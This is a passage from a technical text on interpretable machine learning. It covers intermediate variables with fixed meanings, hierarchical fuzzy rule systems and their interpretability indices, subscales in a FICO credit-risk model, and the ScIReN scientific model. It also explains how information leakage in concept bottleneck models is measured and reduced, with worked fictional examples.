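An additive model with heat maps could represent single edges, but recognising a chair requires many edges in the right arrangement, anywhere in the picture and in any lighting. Even the pairs of pixels are too many to inspect, since a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs and about 1.26 billion pairs.

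Text has similar problems because a word's contribution depends on its neighbours and sometimes on a sentence several pages earlier. For example, "not" reverses the meaning of "good", and a second "not" can reverse it again. A model that adds up the separate effects of words will therefore miss much of the meaning.

The noise argument doesn't help much here. As Rudin puts it, a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, so there is almost no randomness to hide the difference between a good model and a mediocre one. She accepts that very complex networks dominate both vision and language. But the amount of randomness depends on the question as well as the input. A scan may show clearly whether a patient has a tumour but leave it uncertain whether they will be alive in five years.

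A simple model may be good enough for a question like the second once someone has turned the image into meaningful facts, as radiologists did for the mammogram score.

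## Adding intermediate variables with meanings fixed in advance

Sometimes every flat model performs worse than the reference model by more than the agreed margin, for example because the pattern depends on many inputs at once, as parity does. This is the main reason to move from the strict reading of full transparency to the permissive one.

The permissive reading requires each intermediate variable to have a meaning. This is easiest to arrange before training, when the designer can choose a quantity and build the model around it. After training, the designer has to find words that describe whatever a hidden unit has come to compute, and no such words existed for $h_2$ in the loan network.

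Some designers add an intermediate variable because they want to know its value. An ecologist may care more about how fast carbon decays in soil than about the total amount a model predicts. But a lender who only wants to make a long additive model easier to read doesn't need an intermediate variable. The lender can add up the curves for late payments and unpaid bills and print the result as a subtotal called "payment record". Since the subtotal goes straight into the final sum, the model still meets the strict reading.

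### Four decisions before training

The designer has to choose the quantity, its inputs, its scale and the direction of its effect. Here are two variables that a lender might define in this way. (Both are fictional.)

| Decision | Debt burden | Payment-record risk |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of income that goes to debt | Chance of default, judged by the payment record alone |
| Inputs | Income, current repayments, new repayment | Late payments, months since the last one |
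| Scale | Per cent of monthly income | Probability from 0 to 1 |
| Direction | A higher burden never lowers the final risk | A higher value never lowers the final risk |

Debt burden is calculated by a formula with no learned parameters, so under the strict reading it counts as an input. Designers should look for such variables first. Payment-record risk has to be learned, and the four decisions limit what it can become during training.

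In a linear model, fixing each latent's inputs, scale and direction in advance removes the rotation problem completely. If $z_1$ may use only the payment record and $z_2$ only the income figures, an invertible matrix $R$ cannot mix the two latents, because each mixture would contain inputs from both groups. $R$ can still multiply each latent by a number, but the fixed scale determines the size of that number and the fixed direction determines its sign.

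The argument is weaker if a flexible curve follows the variable. Training could then produce the square of the intended quantity, and the next curve could undo this by taking the square root. To prevent this, the designer has to tie the scale to something outside the model, such as how often applicants defaulted.

### Fuzzy rules and the number of them

Hierarchical fuzzy systems, which date from the early 1990s, are among the oldest models in which researchers studied this problem. A *fuzzy rule* is an if-then rule that can apply partly, because each of its labels, such as "high temperature", holds to a degree between 0 and 1.

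Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, gives an example from the textile industry. An expert wrote eight rules for how strongly polyester takes up dye, depending on temperature, time and dye concentration. According to two of them, when the concentration is high, a medium temperature gives a high colour yield and a high temperature gives a very high one.

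*Heuristic Design of Fuzzy Inference Systems* (Ojha, Abraham and Snášel, 2019) describes a common way to calculate the output. Suppose there are only the two rules above, the temperature is medium to degree 0.25 and high to degree 0.75, and the concentration is high to degree 0.8. Multiplying the degrees gives the first rule a strength of 0.2 and the second a strength of 0.6. If "high" stands for a yield of 15 and "very high" for 20, the output is the weighted average, (0.2 × 15 + 0.6 × 20) / 0.8 = 18.75.

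Eight rules like these are easy to read, but a complete flat system needs a rule for every combination of labels. With $m$ labels per variable and $n$ inputs, that is $m^n$ rules. A hierarchical system combines two inputs into an intermediate variable, then combines that variable with a third input, and so on. Each of the $n-1$ stages needs $m^2$ rules, so the total is $(n-1)m^2$.

| Inputs, with three labels each | Flat system | Chain of two-input stages |
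|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 rules | 18 rules |
| 4 | 81 rules | 27 rules |
| 5 | 243 rules | 36 rules |
| 10 | 59,049 rules | 81 rules |

The chain is shorter partly because it can express less. Hüllermeier writes that the approach works if the function has the form $f(x,y,z) = g(x, h(y,z))$, so that $y$ and $z$ affect the output only through the single quantity $h$. Most functions don't have this form. Suppose each label either applies or doesn't, and the output, like each input, has three labels. There are $3^{27}$ ways to fill in the flat table for three inputs but only $3^{18}$ ways to fill in the two stages, so a given chain can reproduce at most one flat table in 19,683. A designer therefore needs a good reason to believe that the inputs combine in the chosen order.

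### Whether fewer rules make a model easier to understand

Magdalena, a fuzzy systems researcher, argued that the shorter rule list improves interpretability only if the intermediate variables mean something. One could also shorten a rule list by replacing five inputs with two weighted mixtures of all five and writing nine rules about the mixtures. But a rule that begins "if mixture 1 is high" is no easier to understand than a rule about temperature, and neither is a rule about an unnamed stage output.

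The usual measures of interpretability ignore this problem. Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues, in *Interpretability Indices for Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*, extended two of them from flat systems to hierarchies. The *Nauck index* multiplies three numbers:

- the number of output labels divided by the total number of conditions in all the rules
- how completely the labels cover each input's range
- one divided by the number of labels per input minus one

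The *Fuzzy index* combines the number of rules, the number of conditions, how many rules use one, two or more inputs, and the average number of labels. Neither index accounts for what a variable means.

For a controller that balances a seesaw, the flat system has 81 rules with four conditions each and seven output labels. Its Nauck index is therefore 7/324 × 1 × 1/2 = 0.011. A hierarchy with three stages of nine rules each scores 0.120 if two stages run in parallel and feed the third, and 0.102 if the stages form a chain. On the Fuzzy index, the flat system scores 0.241, the parallel hierarchy 0.530, and the chain 0.512.

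This comparison heavily favors hierarchies, because Razak and colleagues score each stage separately and then take a weighted average. A hundred stages of nine rules each would score as well as three similar stages. The calculation leaves out the reader's main difficulty, which is understanding how the stages fit together. Razak and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether many layers are easier to interpret than many rules, and that only experiments with users can settle the question.

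Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues then ran such experiments in *Towards a Framework for Capturing Interpretability of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems* (2020). They showed 25 people at a conference on fuzzy systems three models that identify the species of an iris from the length and width of its sepals and petals. One model was flat. The *parallel* model combined the two sepal measurements, separately combined the two petal measurements, and then combined the results. The *serial* model was a chain that added one measurement at a time.

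| Average rank (1 is most interpretable) | Flat | Parallel | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels per variable | 2.3 (16 rules) | 1.3 (12 rules) | 2.5 (12 rules) |
| Three labels per variable | 2.4 (81 rules) | 1.4 (27 rules) | 2.2 (27 rules) |

The practitioners clearly preferred the parallel model to the serial one, although both have the same number of rules. They ranked the serial model about the same as the flat model, even when it had only a third as many rules. Several participants commented that classifying sepals and petals separately was natural, and Razak and colleagues attribute the result to this structure in the flower rather than to parallel designs in general.

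This fits Magdalena's argument well but doesn't prove it, because the parallel model also has fewer layers. A parallel model that paired sepal length with petal width would have separated the two explanations, but the study didn't include one. The study also asked people only which model seemed more interpretable and didn't test whether they understood it.

A second study used models of a rotary crane, whose variables mean less to most people. Forty participants compared pairs of designs online. In one comparison, 21 preferred a flat system, 11 preferred a two-stage hierarchy and 8 saw no difference, although the flat system scored 0.02 on the index and the hierarchy about 0.21. In some other pairs, more participants preferred the design with more stages. Razak and colleagues tried several ways of combining the stage scores, and the best matched the answers of an average of 17 of the 40 participants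 per comparison.

*Towards designing and measuring interpretable hierarchical fuzzy systems* (Razak, 2020) turns this work into five design guidelines and applies them to a decision aid for a neonatal intensive care unit. The guidelines build on the same kind of index, so a designer who follows them still has to ask separately what each stage's output means.

### Subscales in a credit-risk model

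The intermediate variables in the two-layer model from FICO's challenge have meanings that an auditor can check against data. The dataset has 23 inputs for about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit, and the model predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Chen, Rudin and colleagues based the model's ten subscales, such as "Delinquency" and "Trade Open Time", on the description that came with the data (*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*). FICO builds its own scores in a similar way, combining five categories such as payment history and amounts owed.

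If $r_k$ is the risk that subscale $k$ produces, the two layers are

$$r_k = \sigma\Big(\sum_{p \in \text{group } k} f_p(x_p)\Big), \qquad \text{final risk} = \sigma\Big(w_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k r_k\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, each $f_p$ is a step-shaped function of one input, and the $w_k$ are learned weights. The "External Risk Estimate" subscale has only one input:

| External risk estimate | Points |
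|---|---|
| Under 64 | 1.799 |
| 64–70 | 1.017 |
| 71–75 | 0.269 |
| 76–80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* explains how training ensures that a worse estimate never reduces the points in such a table. Everyone with a known value starts at −1.094. A value under 81 adds 0.768, a value under 76 adds another 0.595, a value under 71 adds another 0.748, and a value under 64 adds another 0.782. Training may not make any of these steps negative. The weight $w_k$ must not be negative either, or the second layer would reverse the effect.

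These *monotonic constraints* don't cover missing values, though. One of the three codes for a missing estimate gets 1.094 points, slightly more than a known estimate of 65 gets. Judging by its name, the external estimate may also come from someone else's model.

A subscale gets its meaning from the way it is trained. In the simplest version, the designers fit each subscale as a separate model of default, using only its own inputs. Its output is then an estimate of the risk of default given those inputs, and anyone with the data can test it. For example, about 80% of the applicants to whom the Delinquency subscale gives a risk near 80% should have defaulted. This holds only for applicants like those in the data, about half of whom defaulted. If the designers trained all the layers together for final accuracy alone, nothing would keep the subscales close to observed default rates. They also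 tried training for a combination of subscale accuracy and final accuracy, and got almost identical results.

Chen, Rudin and colleagues compared the model with common machine learning methods on five random splits of the data and reported no loss of accuracy. Each test set had about 2,000 applicants. If two models disagreed on a tenth of them, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy on one split would be about ±1.4 percentage points, so a one-point loss could easily go unnoticed. A model of the same form in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) had an AUC of 0.812, meaning it ranked a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter 81% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show whether a black box would do better.

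Equal accuracy is also expected on data this noisy, so it is little evidence that the grouping is right. To test this, a designer could shuffle the 23 inputs into ten random groups of the same sizes and retrain the model. If the shuffled model predicts just as well, the names of the subscales depend entirely on the designer's judgement.

To explain a decision, the method multiplies each subscale's risk by its weight, picks the two subscales with the largest products, and lists the two most important factors from each. For one applicant with a 95.2% risk, the top subscales were Delinquency with 1.973 points and Trade Open Time with 1.947. Two of the four factors listed were that the average age of the applicant's accounts was at most 48 months and that it was at most 69 months, although the first implies the second.

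The ranking can also be misleading. Suppose the average risk on each of two subscales is 50%. An applicant has a risk of 50% on the first, which has a weight of 4, and 95% on the second, which has a weight of 2. The products of weight and risk are 2.0 and 1.9, so the first subscale ranks higher even though the applicant is average on it. Measuring each risk from the average gives contributions of 0 and 0.9, which better explain why this applicant is riskier than others.

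### Quantities that a formula can supply

Zhan and Kang (2025), in *A general, flexible and harmonious framework to construct interpretable functions*, propose a general method for building layered formulas. Users first agree on a few candidate functions for each layer that make sense in their field. The method fits every combination and chooses the one with the smallest value of

$$\frac{\text{error of the formula}}{\text{error of a large neural network}} - 1 + \lambda \times (\text{number of parameters}),$$

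where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for complexity.

In one of their examples, a drug company must decide after a trial with 40 patients whether to run a larger one. The company goes ahead if there is more than an 80% probability that the drug's response rate reaches a minimum level and more than a 10% probability that it reaches a more ambitious level. While planning the first trial, the company wants to know how likely it is to go ahead, given the two levels and the drug's true response rate.

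Zhan and Kang tried 18 candidate formulas with these three numbers as inputs. They then replaced the two levels with intermediate variables, the probabilities of reaching each level if the trial turned out exactly as expected. All 18 formulas had lower errors with the new variables. This is not very surprising, because the company's own rule uses such probabilities, so the new variables already include much of its calculation. But experts often know part of the answer, and it would be wasteful to make the model learn that part from data.

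Zhan and Kang warn that an intermediate variable can also discard information, and recommend testing the original inputs alongside it. Testing them is especially important when the variable replaces its inputs completely. For instance, a lender who keeps only the debt burden cannot tell a rich applicant with large debts from a poor one with small debts.

### Quantities from a scientific model

Scientists often have equations that connect an observable result to quantities they cannot measure everywhere. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)*, use such equations to give learned variables a meaning. Their model has three parts:

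1. A transparent *encoder* estimates the hidden quantities from inputs such as climate and soil type. In the simplest version, each estimate is a sum of one-input curves, as in an additive model. A two-layer version applies further curves to such sums, which creates new intermediate variables that need names of their own.
2. A constraint keeps each quantity within a range that scientists consider possible.
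3. A fixed *decoder*, which consists of existing scientific equations, converts the quantities into a prediction.

To constrain the estimates, earlier work used an S-shaped curve. The encoder had to learn the inverse curve to cancel it out, which made a straight-line relationship look complicated. Fan and colleagues instead use a straight line that goes flat at the two limits, and add a penalty that keeps the estimates away from the flat parts.

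The decoder for one of their tests calculates how much carbon dioxide an ecosystem breathes out at temperature $T$, in degrees Celsius:

$$R = R_b \cdot Q^{(T-15)/10}.$$

$R_b$ is the base respiration, which the encoder estimates separately for each case, and $Q$ is a single learned number for how strongly respiration responds to temperature.

The equation alone doesn't fix the meaning of $R_b$. At 25 degrees, $R_b = 3$ and $Q = 2$ give a respiration of 6, and so do $R_b = 4$ and $Q = 1.5$. If $R_b$ can vary with temperature, it can compensate for a wrong $Q$ at every temperature without changing the predictions. Fan and colleagues therefore penalise the encoder for using many inputs, which makes $R_b$ less likely to depend on temperature.

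To check whether the model finds the right hidden quantities, they generated artificial data from quantities they had chosen themselves. They compared ScIReN with hybrids that use the same decoder but an opaque neural network as the encoder. The table gives $R^2$ for the observed output and for the hidden quantities. (A negative value is worse than always guessing the average.)

| Artificial data | Model | Observed output | Hidden quantities |
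|---|---|---|---|
| Respiration, straight-line relationship | Opaque encoder, curved constraint | 0.972 | 0.818 |
| | Opaque encoder, straight constraint | 0.976 | 0.941 |
| | ScIReN | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Respiration, V-shaped relationship | Opaque encoder, curved constraint | 0.948 | −0.265 |
| | Opaque encoder, straight constraint | 0.961 | 0.949 |
| | ScIReN, two-layer encoder | 0.961 | 0.993 |
| Soil carbon | Opaque encoder, curved constraint | 0.996 | 0.226 |
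| | Opaque encoder, straight constraint | 0.995 | 0.721 |
| | ScIReN | 0.999 | 0.989 |

The first hybrid soil model predicted the observed carbon almost perfectly but got the hidden quantities badly wrong, even though its intermediate variables had scientific names and plausible ranges and fed into a respected set of equations. Good predictions are therefore not enough to show that a variable has its intended meaning.

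ScIReN did much better, but the artificial data suited it. Fan and colleagues built few relationships into the data, most of them simple, and ScIReN's penalties favour models with few, simple relationships. In the soil test, only eight of the forty possible links between inputs and hidden quantities were real. If base respiration in a real forest depends on temperature through some other process, the penalties could hide that dependence.

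We can't use the real soil data to check whether ScIReN's values for the hidden quantities are correct, because nobody has measured the true values. ScIReN's simplest version had an $R^2$ of 0.582, compared with 0.589 for the best hybrid and 0.552 for a neural network without the equations, and all three varied a lot between splits of the data. By average absolute error, the plain network was slightly better than ScIReN. Fan and colleagues report that the learned relationships agree with ecological knowledge, which is reassuring but a much weaker check than the one on artificial data.

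The soil equations contain 21 unknown quantities and track carbon in 140 pools, one for each combination of 20 depths and seven materials. Many different settings of the unknowns fit the observations about equally well, so in the artificial test Fan and colleagues estimated only the four that most affect the predictions and left the rest at standard values. The encoder's results can also vary with its starting point and settings. The simplest version meets the strict reading because only fixed equations follow the learned curves, but a reader needs to know soil science to understand what those equations do.

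### Groups that do not belong together and outputs that nobody can name

A subscale fails if its inputs don't belong together. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) defines subscales as a *partition* of the inputs that the modeller chooses in advance, so every input has to go into exactly one group. The modeller therefore has to decide where to put inputs that don't fit in any group.

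Suppose a lender puts the number of recent credit applications and the age of the oldest account into a subscale called "other history". A risk of 70% could then mean that someone has applied for many loans or that they are new to credit. Both applicants would see the same name and number, but they would need different advice. Giving each input its own subscale would be better, even if that makes the list longer.

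A partition can also separate inputs that belong together. If late payments matter mostly for people with short credit histories, but the two inputs are in different subscales, neither subscale can represent this. The second layer receives only the two risks, and in the FICO model it can only add them with fixed weights. A designer who suspects such a connection should move the inputs into one subscale and give it a heat map for the pair.

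The other failure is a stage output that no one can label. Zhan and Kang's method produced one when they used it to find the number of patients per group for the first stage of a clinical trial. The chosen formula is

$$n_1 = 0.056\left(\frac{z + 1.64}{\mu}\right)^2 + 0.758\left(\frac{z - 0.49}{\mu} + 1.40\right)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the expected effect of the treatment and $z$ depends on the error rates the researchers will accept. Both terms resemble the standard textbook formula, which presumably makes the result look familiar to a statistician. But for an effect of 0.3, a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing a real effect, the first term is about 11 patients and the second about 49. Nobody can say what the 11 patients are for.

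Learned fuzzy systems have this problem even with their inputs. Hüllermeier points out that training adjusts the labels to improve predictions, so the set called "medium temperature" may end up covering a range that nobody would call medium. Someone who receives the rules from an algorithm has to guess what the labels mean, unlike an expert who writes the rules.

If a stage output has no name, the designer can often remove the stage. In a chain with three labels per variable, merging two stages into one that takes three inputs replaces 18 rules with 27. But if those three inputs are original ones, every condition in the merged stage refers to a quantity that the reader already knows.

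## Checking that a learned concept means what its name says

A designer can give a subscale its meaning partly by choosing its inputs. This doesn't work for an X-ray, because the same pixels may show a fracture, a dislocation and much else. The usual alternative is to have people label the intermediate variables in the training data, then train the model to predict those labels. But a model can predict every label correctly and still use the variables to pass on other information, so an auditor has to check more than the accuracy of the predicted labels.

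### Predicting concepts before the output

In a *concept bottleneck model*, a *concept predictor*, $g$, estimates a set of named concepts from the input, and an *output head*, $f$, predicts the output from those estimates alone. Training requires examples with an input $x$, the true concepts $c$ and the correct output $y$. Researchers often test these models on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, often using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as "has black wings".

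In 2020, Koh and colleagues described three ways to train the two parts. Let $\mathcal{L}_c$ measure the errors in the concepts and $\mathcal{L}_y$ the errors in the output.

| Training | Concept predictor | Output head |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | minimise $\mathcal{L}_c(g(x), c)$ | minimise $\mathcal{L}_y(f(c), y)$ |
| Sequential | minimise $\mathcal{L}_c(g(x), c)$ | minimise $\mathcal{L}_y(f(g(x)), y)$, with $g$ fixed |
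| Joint | with the head: minimise $\lambda\mathcal{L}_c(g(x), c) + \mathcal{L}_y(f(g(x)), y)$ | with the predictor |

In independent training, the head learns from true concepts but later receives predicted ones. In sequential training, it learns from the predicted concepts. Joint training adjusts the head and the concept predictor together, so errors in the output also change the concept predictor. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much concept errors count in joint training. If it is zero, nothing in the training makes the variables match their names.

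The head may receive each concept as a probability, as the unbounded score that is converted into that probability (a *logit*), or as a 0 or 1. Below, "soft" models use probabilities and "logit" models use logits, both with joint training. "Hard" models use zeros and ones, with independent training.

If the values match the concepts they are named after, such a model is fully transparent under the permissive reading. A doctor who notices a wrong value can also correct it and should get a better prediction. Researchers call such a correction an *intervention*.

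### A concept that is always right and still leaks

Suppose a model decides which patients to refer to a specialist. A referral is right if the X-ray shows a fracture ($c_1$), a dislocation ($c_2$) or both. Half the patients have a fracture, and half of each group have a dislocation. (All figures are fictional.)

| Fracture | Dislocation | Share of patients | Right output | Predicted value for "fracture" |
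|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes or no | 50% | refer | 0.9 |
| no | yes | 25% | refer | 0.3 |
| no | no | 25% | do not refer | 0.05 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the predicted value correctly shows whether each patient has a fracture. Its AUC is also perfect, because it ranks every patient with a fracture above every patient without one. But a value of 0.3 means that the patient has a dislocation, not a 30% chance of a fracture. Anyone who knows this can find the right output from the fracture value alone by referring every patient with a value above 0.2.

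We can measure the extra information in bits. Since three quarters of the patients need a referral, the uncertainty about the output is

$$H(y) = -\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac34 - \tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14 = 0.811 \text{ bits}.$$

Half the patients have a fracture, and for them, knowing this determines the output. For the other half, both outputs remain equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty left is 0.5 bits, so the true concept carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about the output. The predicted value determines the output for every patient, so it carries all 0.811 bits. The difference of 0.5 bits is *leakage*, information that a concept's value carries beyond what its name covers.

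Now suppose training produces a head that uses only the fracture value, and its output is "refer" whenever that value is above 0.2. A doctor examines a patient who has only a dislocation and correctly changes the fracture value from 0.3 to 0. The output changes to "don't refer", even though the patient needs a referral. Setting the dislocation value to 1 doesn't help, because the head gives it no weight. If doctors corrected every concept for every patient, the model's accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%.

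Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards a variable for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for carrying other information. A variable could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. Labels therefore do much to stop the rotation of latents, since each variable has to predict its own concept, but each variable can still encode a lot of other information.

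### Measuring the extra information

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned this comparison between true and predicted concepts into two scores. The *concepts-task leakage* score of concept $i$ is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $c_i$ is the true concept, $\hat c_i$ its predicted value, and $I$ the information that one quantity carries about another. For the fracture value it is 0.5/0.811, or 0.62. The *interconcept leakage* score does the same for two concepts. Let $s(a, b)$ be the information that two quantities share, divided by the geometric mean of their uncertainties. Then

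$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; s(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - s(c_i, c_j)\right).$$

If the dislocation value follows the same pattern as the fracture value, each has an uncertainty of 1.5 bits and they share 1 bit. The true concepts are independent, so the score is 1/1.5, or 0.67.

An auditor who has labelled test cases can then proceed as follows:

1. Train a separate head on the true concepts and record its accuracy. This is the best that a head of that kind can do if the concepts mean exactly what their names say.
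2. Calculate the concepts-task score for each concept and the interconcept score for each pair.
3. Replace the predicted concepts with the true ones, one at a time and in random order, and record the accuracy after each replacement.
4. Subtract the accuracy after all the replacements from the accuracy in step 1.

For the X-ray model, step 4 gives 100% − 75%, or 25 percentage points. Parisini and colleagues treat a poor result under intervention in an ordinary concept bottleneck model as proof of leakage, but a good result doesn't rule out leakage.

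They tried the procedure on three artificial datasets, CUB and a collection of skin images. In one comparison, two soft models of simple 3D scenes both predicted the concepts and the output with 100% accuracy. When every concept was replaced with its true value, one model matched the accuracy of the head trained on true concepts. The other, trained with a tenth of the weight on concept errors, was 67 percentage points worse. Its leakage scores were clearly higher, but none of the usual accuracy measures revealed the problem.

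Across eight versions of the datasets, the correlation between the concepts-task score and the loss of accuracy in step 4 ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. In all eight, this score correlated more strongly with the loss than an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, did. The interconcept score correlated more strongly than the older measure in five of the eight. The lowest correlation for the concepts-task score, 0.49, came from the skin images, the only medical data, where the score explained about a quarter of the variation between models. So the scores are useful for choosing between versions of a model, but they can't replace the interventions.

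Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage differently, as $I(y; \hat c \mid c)$, the information that all the predicted concepts together add about the output once all the true concepts are known. This is zero for the X-ray model, even though the fracture value is misleading, because the true concepts determine the output. The measure detects only information from outside the concept set.

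But it can detect leakage that the other scores miss. Suppose a model encodes an unlabelled fact in whether two concept values agree in some small detail. If the fact is true for half the patients, each value alone may carry no extra information about it, and the two values may carry none about each other. A head with hidden units could still recover the fact by comparing the values, so it makes sense to calculate both kinds of measure.

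All of these numbers are estimates. Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts, then comparing how well they predict the output. In their experiments on artificial data, the estimate depended on the type of classifier, and the smallest datasets sometimes gave negative estimates, although leakage cannot be negative.

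A low leakage score also doesn't show that the head uses the concepts at all. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores for four kinds of concept model, each trained once. One kind predicts the output from the image instead of from its concepts, so it scored only 0.0017 and 0.0000, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for the ordinary concept bottleneck model.

### Four causes of leakage

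Parisini and colleagues trained models under different conditions to find out what makes leakage worse. Giving too little weight to concept errors is one cause. In the X-ray example, raising the fracture value from 0.05 to 0.3 for patients with only a dislocation increases the average logistic loss for that concept by about 0.08. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the change reduces the total loss whenever it lowers the output loss by more than about 0.0008.

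A larger $\lambda$ reduced leakage in the experiments, but never to zero. Training often failed when $\lambda$ was above about 10. On one artificial dataset, for instance, only three of five runs reached 90% accuracy on the output. On another, leakage rose again.

Leakage also increases when the values can carry more information than the labels. A yes-or-no label needs one bit, but a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and a logit can be any real number. Logit models leaked more than soft models even at their best setting of $\lambda$.

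The concept set may be incomplete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the image contains any hint of this, the model can learn to store it in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade also erases or changes that hint. Such leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed some of the concepts from each dataset.

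The remaining cause is an output head that is too simple. Designers often choose a linear head because people can read its weights, but this may make the concepts themselves harder to read. A linear head can't represent an output that depends on combinations of concepts, so joint training may build the combinations into the concept values instead. This happened in seven of nine comparisons, and a larger $\lambda$ generally didn't fix it.

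### Concept embedding models

A *concept embedding model* represents each concept by lists of numbers instead of a single value. For every image, the network computes a vector $\hat c_i^+$ for "concept $i$ is present", a vector $\hat c_i^-$ for "concept $i$ is absent", and a probability $\hat c_i$. The head receives the mixture

$$\hat c_i\,\hat c_i^+ + (1-\hat c_i)\,\hat c_i^-.$$

These models often predict about as well as networks without concepts. Parisini and colleagues dispute the designers' claim that they offer both accuracy and interpretability. The concept labels supervise only the probability, so the vectors can pass almost any information from the image to the head.

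In their experiments, output accuracy rose with the amount of information the vectors carried about the output, and had no clear relation to concept accuracy. They also cite an earlier result in which removing up to 90% of the concepts from CUB left accuracy essentially unchanged. If the model had been predicting the output from the concepts, removing most of them should have lowered accuracy.

More supervision did not help either. As $\lambda$ increased, the probabilities became cleaner, but the vectors carried *more* information about other concepts.

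Interventions are also a poor test of these models. To make the models respond to corrections, training randomly replaces some of the probabilities with their true values, which select the vector for "present" or "absent". But the network computes both vectors from the same image, so training can put more information about the output into the vector that the true value will select. A later correction then improves the prediction by switching to the vector with more of this information, even if the concept itself contributes little. Parisini and colleagues call this *alignment leakage* and found it on two of their five datasets, including CUB.

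### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 and train the concept predictor and the head independently. In the X-ray example, 0.3 and 0.05 both become 0, so the head has to use the dislocation concept. Independent training is also needed because the predictor's mistakes can still carry information after rounding. If the predictor wrongly reports fractures mainly in patients with dislocations, a head trained on its predictions can learn to use that pattern. Training the head on the true concepts instead prevents this.

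However, the head can no longer distinguish a doubtful fracture scored at 0.51 from a clear one at 0.99. The model also cannot compensate for missing concepts.

Adding the missing concepts is better when someone can label them. Parisini and colleagues recommend checking for missing concepts by training several heads on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If a more complex head does much better, the linear head was too simple. If no head does well, the concepts are incomplete. Removing 8 of the 18 concepts used for the skin images, for example, lowered accuracy from 99.9% to 84.0%.

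Some designers reduce labelling by using a language model to list concepts and another model to score each image on them. But the head still learns from soft scores, so Parisini and colleagues expect the resulting models to leak in the same way as sequentially trained ones.

Almudévar and colleagues instead change the training objective. For a yes-or-no concept, their method sets a target of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and adds the penalty

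$$\gamma \times (\text{value} - \text{target})^2$$

to the loss, up to a constant factor. It also adds random noise to the values during training, which blurs small differences. In the X-ray example, patients with only a dislocation and patients with neither injury have the same target for "fracture", so any difference between their values costs something. This is an *information bottleneck*, a limit on how much a variable may carry beyond what it is meant to represent.

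The targets also make interventions well defined. In an ordinary logit model, certainty that a concept is present corresponds to an infinite score, so researchers usually insert the 95th percentile of the observed scores for a present concept and the 5th percentile for an absent one. With the new method, the doctor's correction sets the value to 3 or −3.

Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by leaving some facts about each image out of the concept set and calculating how much of the uncertainty about those facts the model's variables removed. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with the strictest version of their method.

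| Dataset and output | Uncertainty removed, ordinary | Uncertainty removed, strict | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, object shape | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D, object shape | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10, object type | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB, bird species | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2, animal | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

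Concept accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower output accuracy is not a defect, since the ordinary models had relied on information that their concepts didn't cover. On Shapes3D, the concepts were the object's colour and size, which are almost useless for predicting its shape, so nearly all of the ordinary model's success came from leakage.

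The Shapes3D results also show that a leakage measure that tests for a few chosen facts can easily miss the one that the predictions depend on. With the mildest penalty, the variables removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the omitted facts, the colours of the floor and wall. Accuracy was still 100%, so the variables must have encoded the shape itself.

Even the strictest penalty hardly reduced leakage on the photographs in CIFAR-10. The method worked best on simple computer-generated scenes, and the researchers acknowledge that removing leakage completely is difficult for more varied images. Still, mild and medium penalties gave the best results under intervention on CIFAR-10 and CUB, especially when only some concepts had been corrected.

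### The case for allowing some leakage

If these remedies remove leakage from a model whose concepts are incomplete, the model is bound to be inaccurate, and few people will use it. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that concepts are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need.

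Espinosa Zarlenga proposes that leakage is *benign* if it meets two conditions. The head receives a part that an intervention changes and a residual, $R$, that the intervention does not change.

- *Sufficiency*: the residual contains everything in the input that helps to predict the output and isn't in the concepts, so that $I(y; R \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c)$.
- *Localisation*: what a concept contributes to predicting the output is in the part that an intervention on it changes.

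For example, if bone density affected referrals but nobody had labelled it, the residual would represent the density and the fracture value only the fracture.

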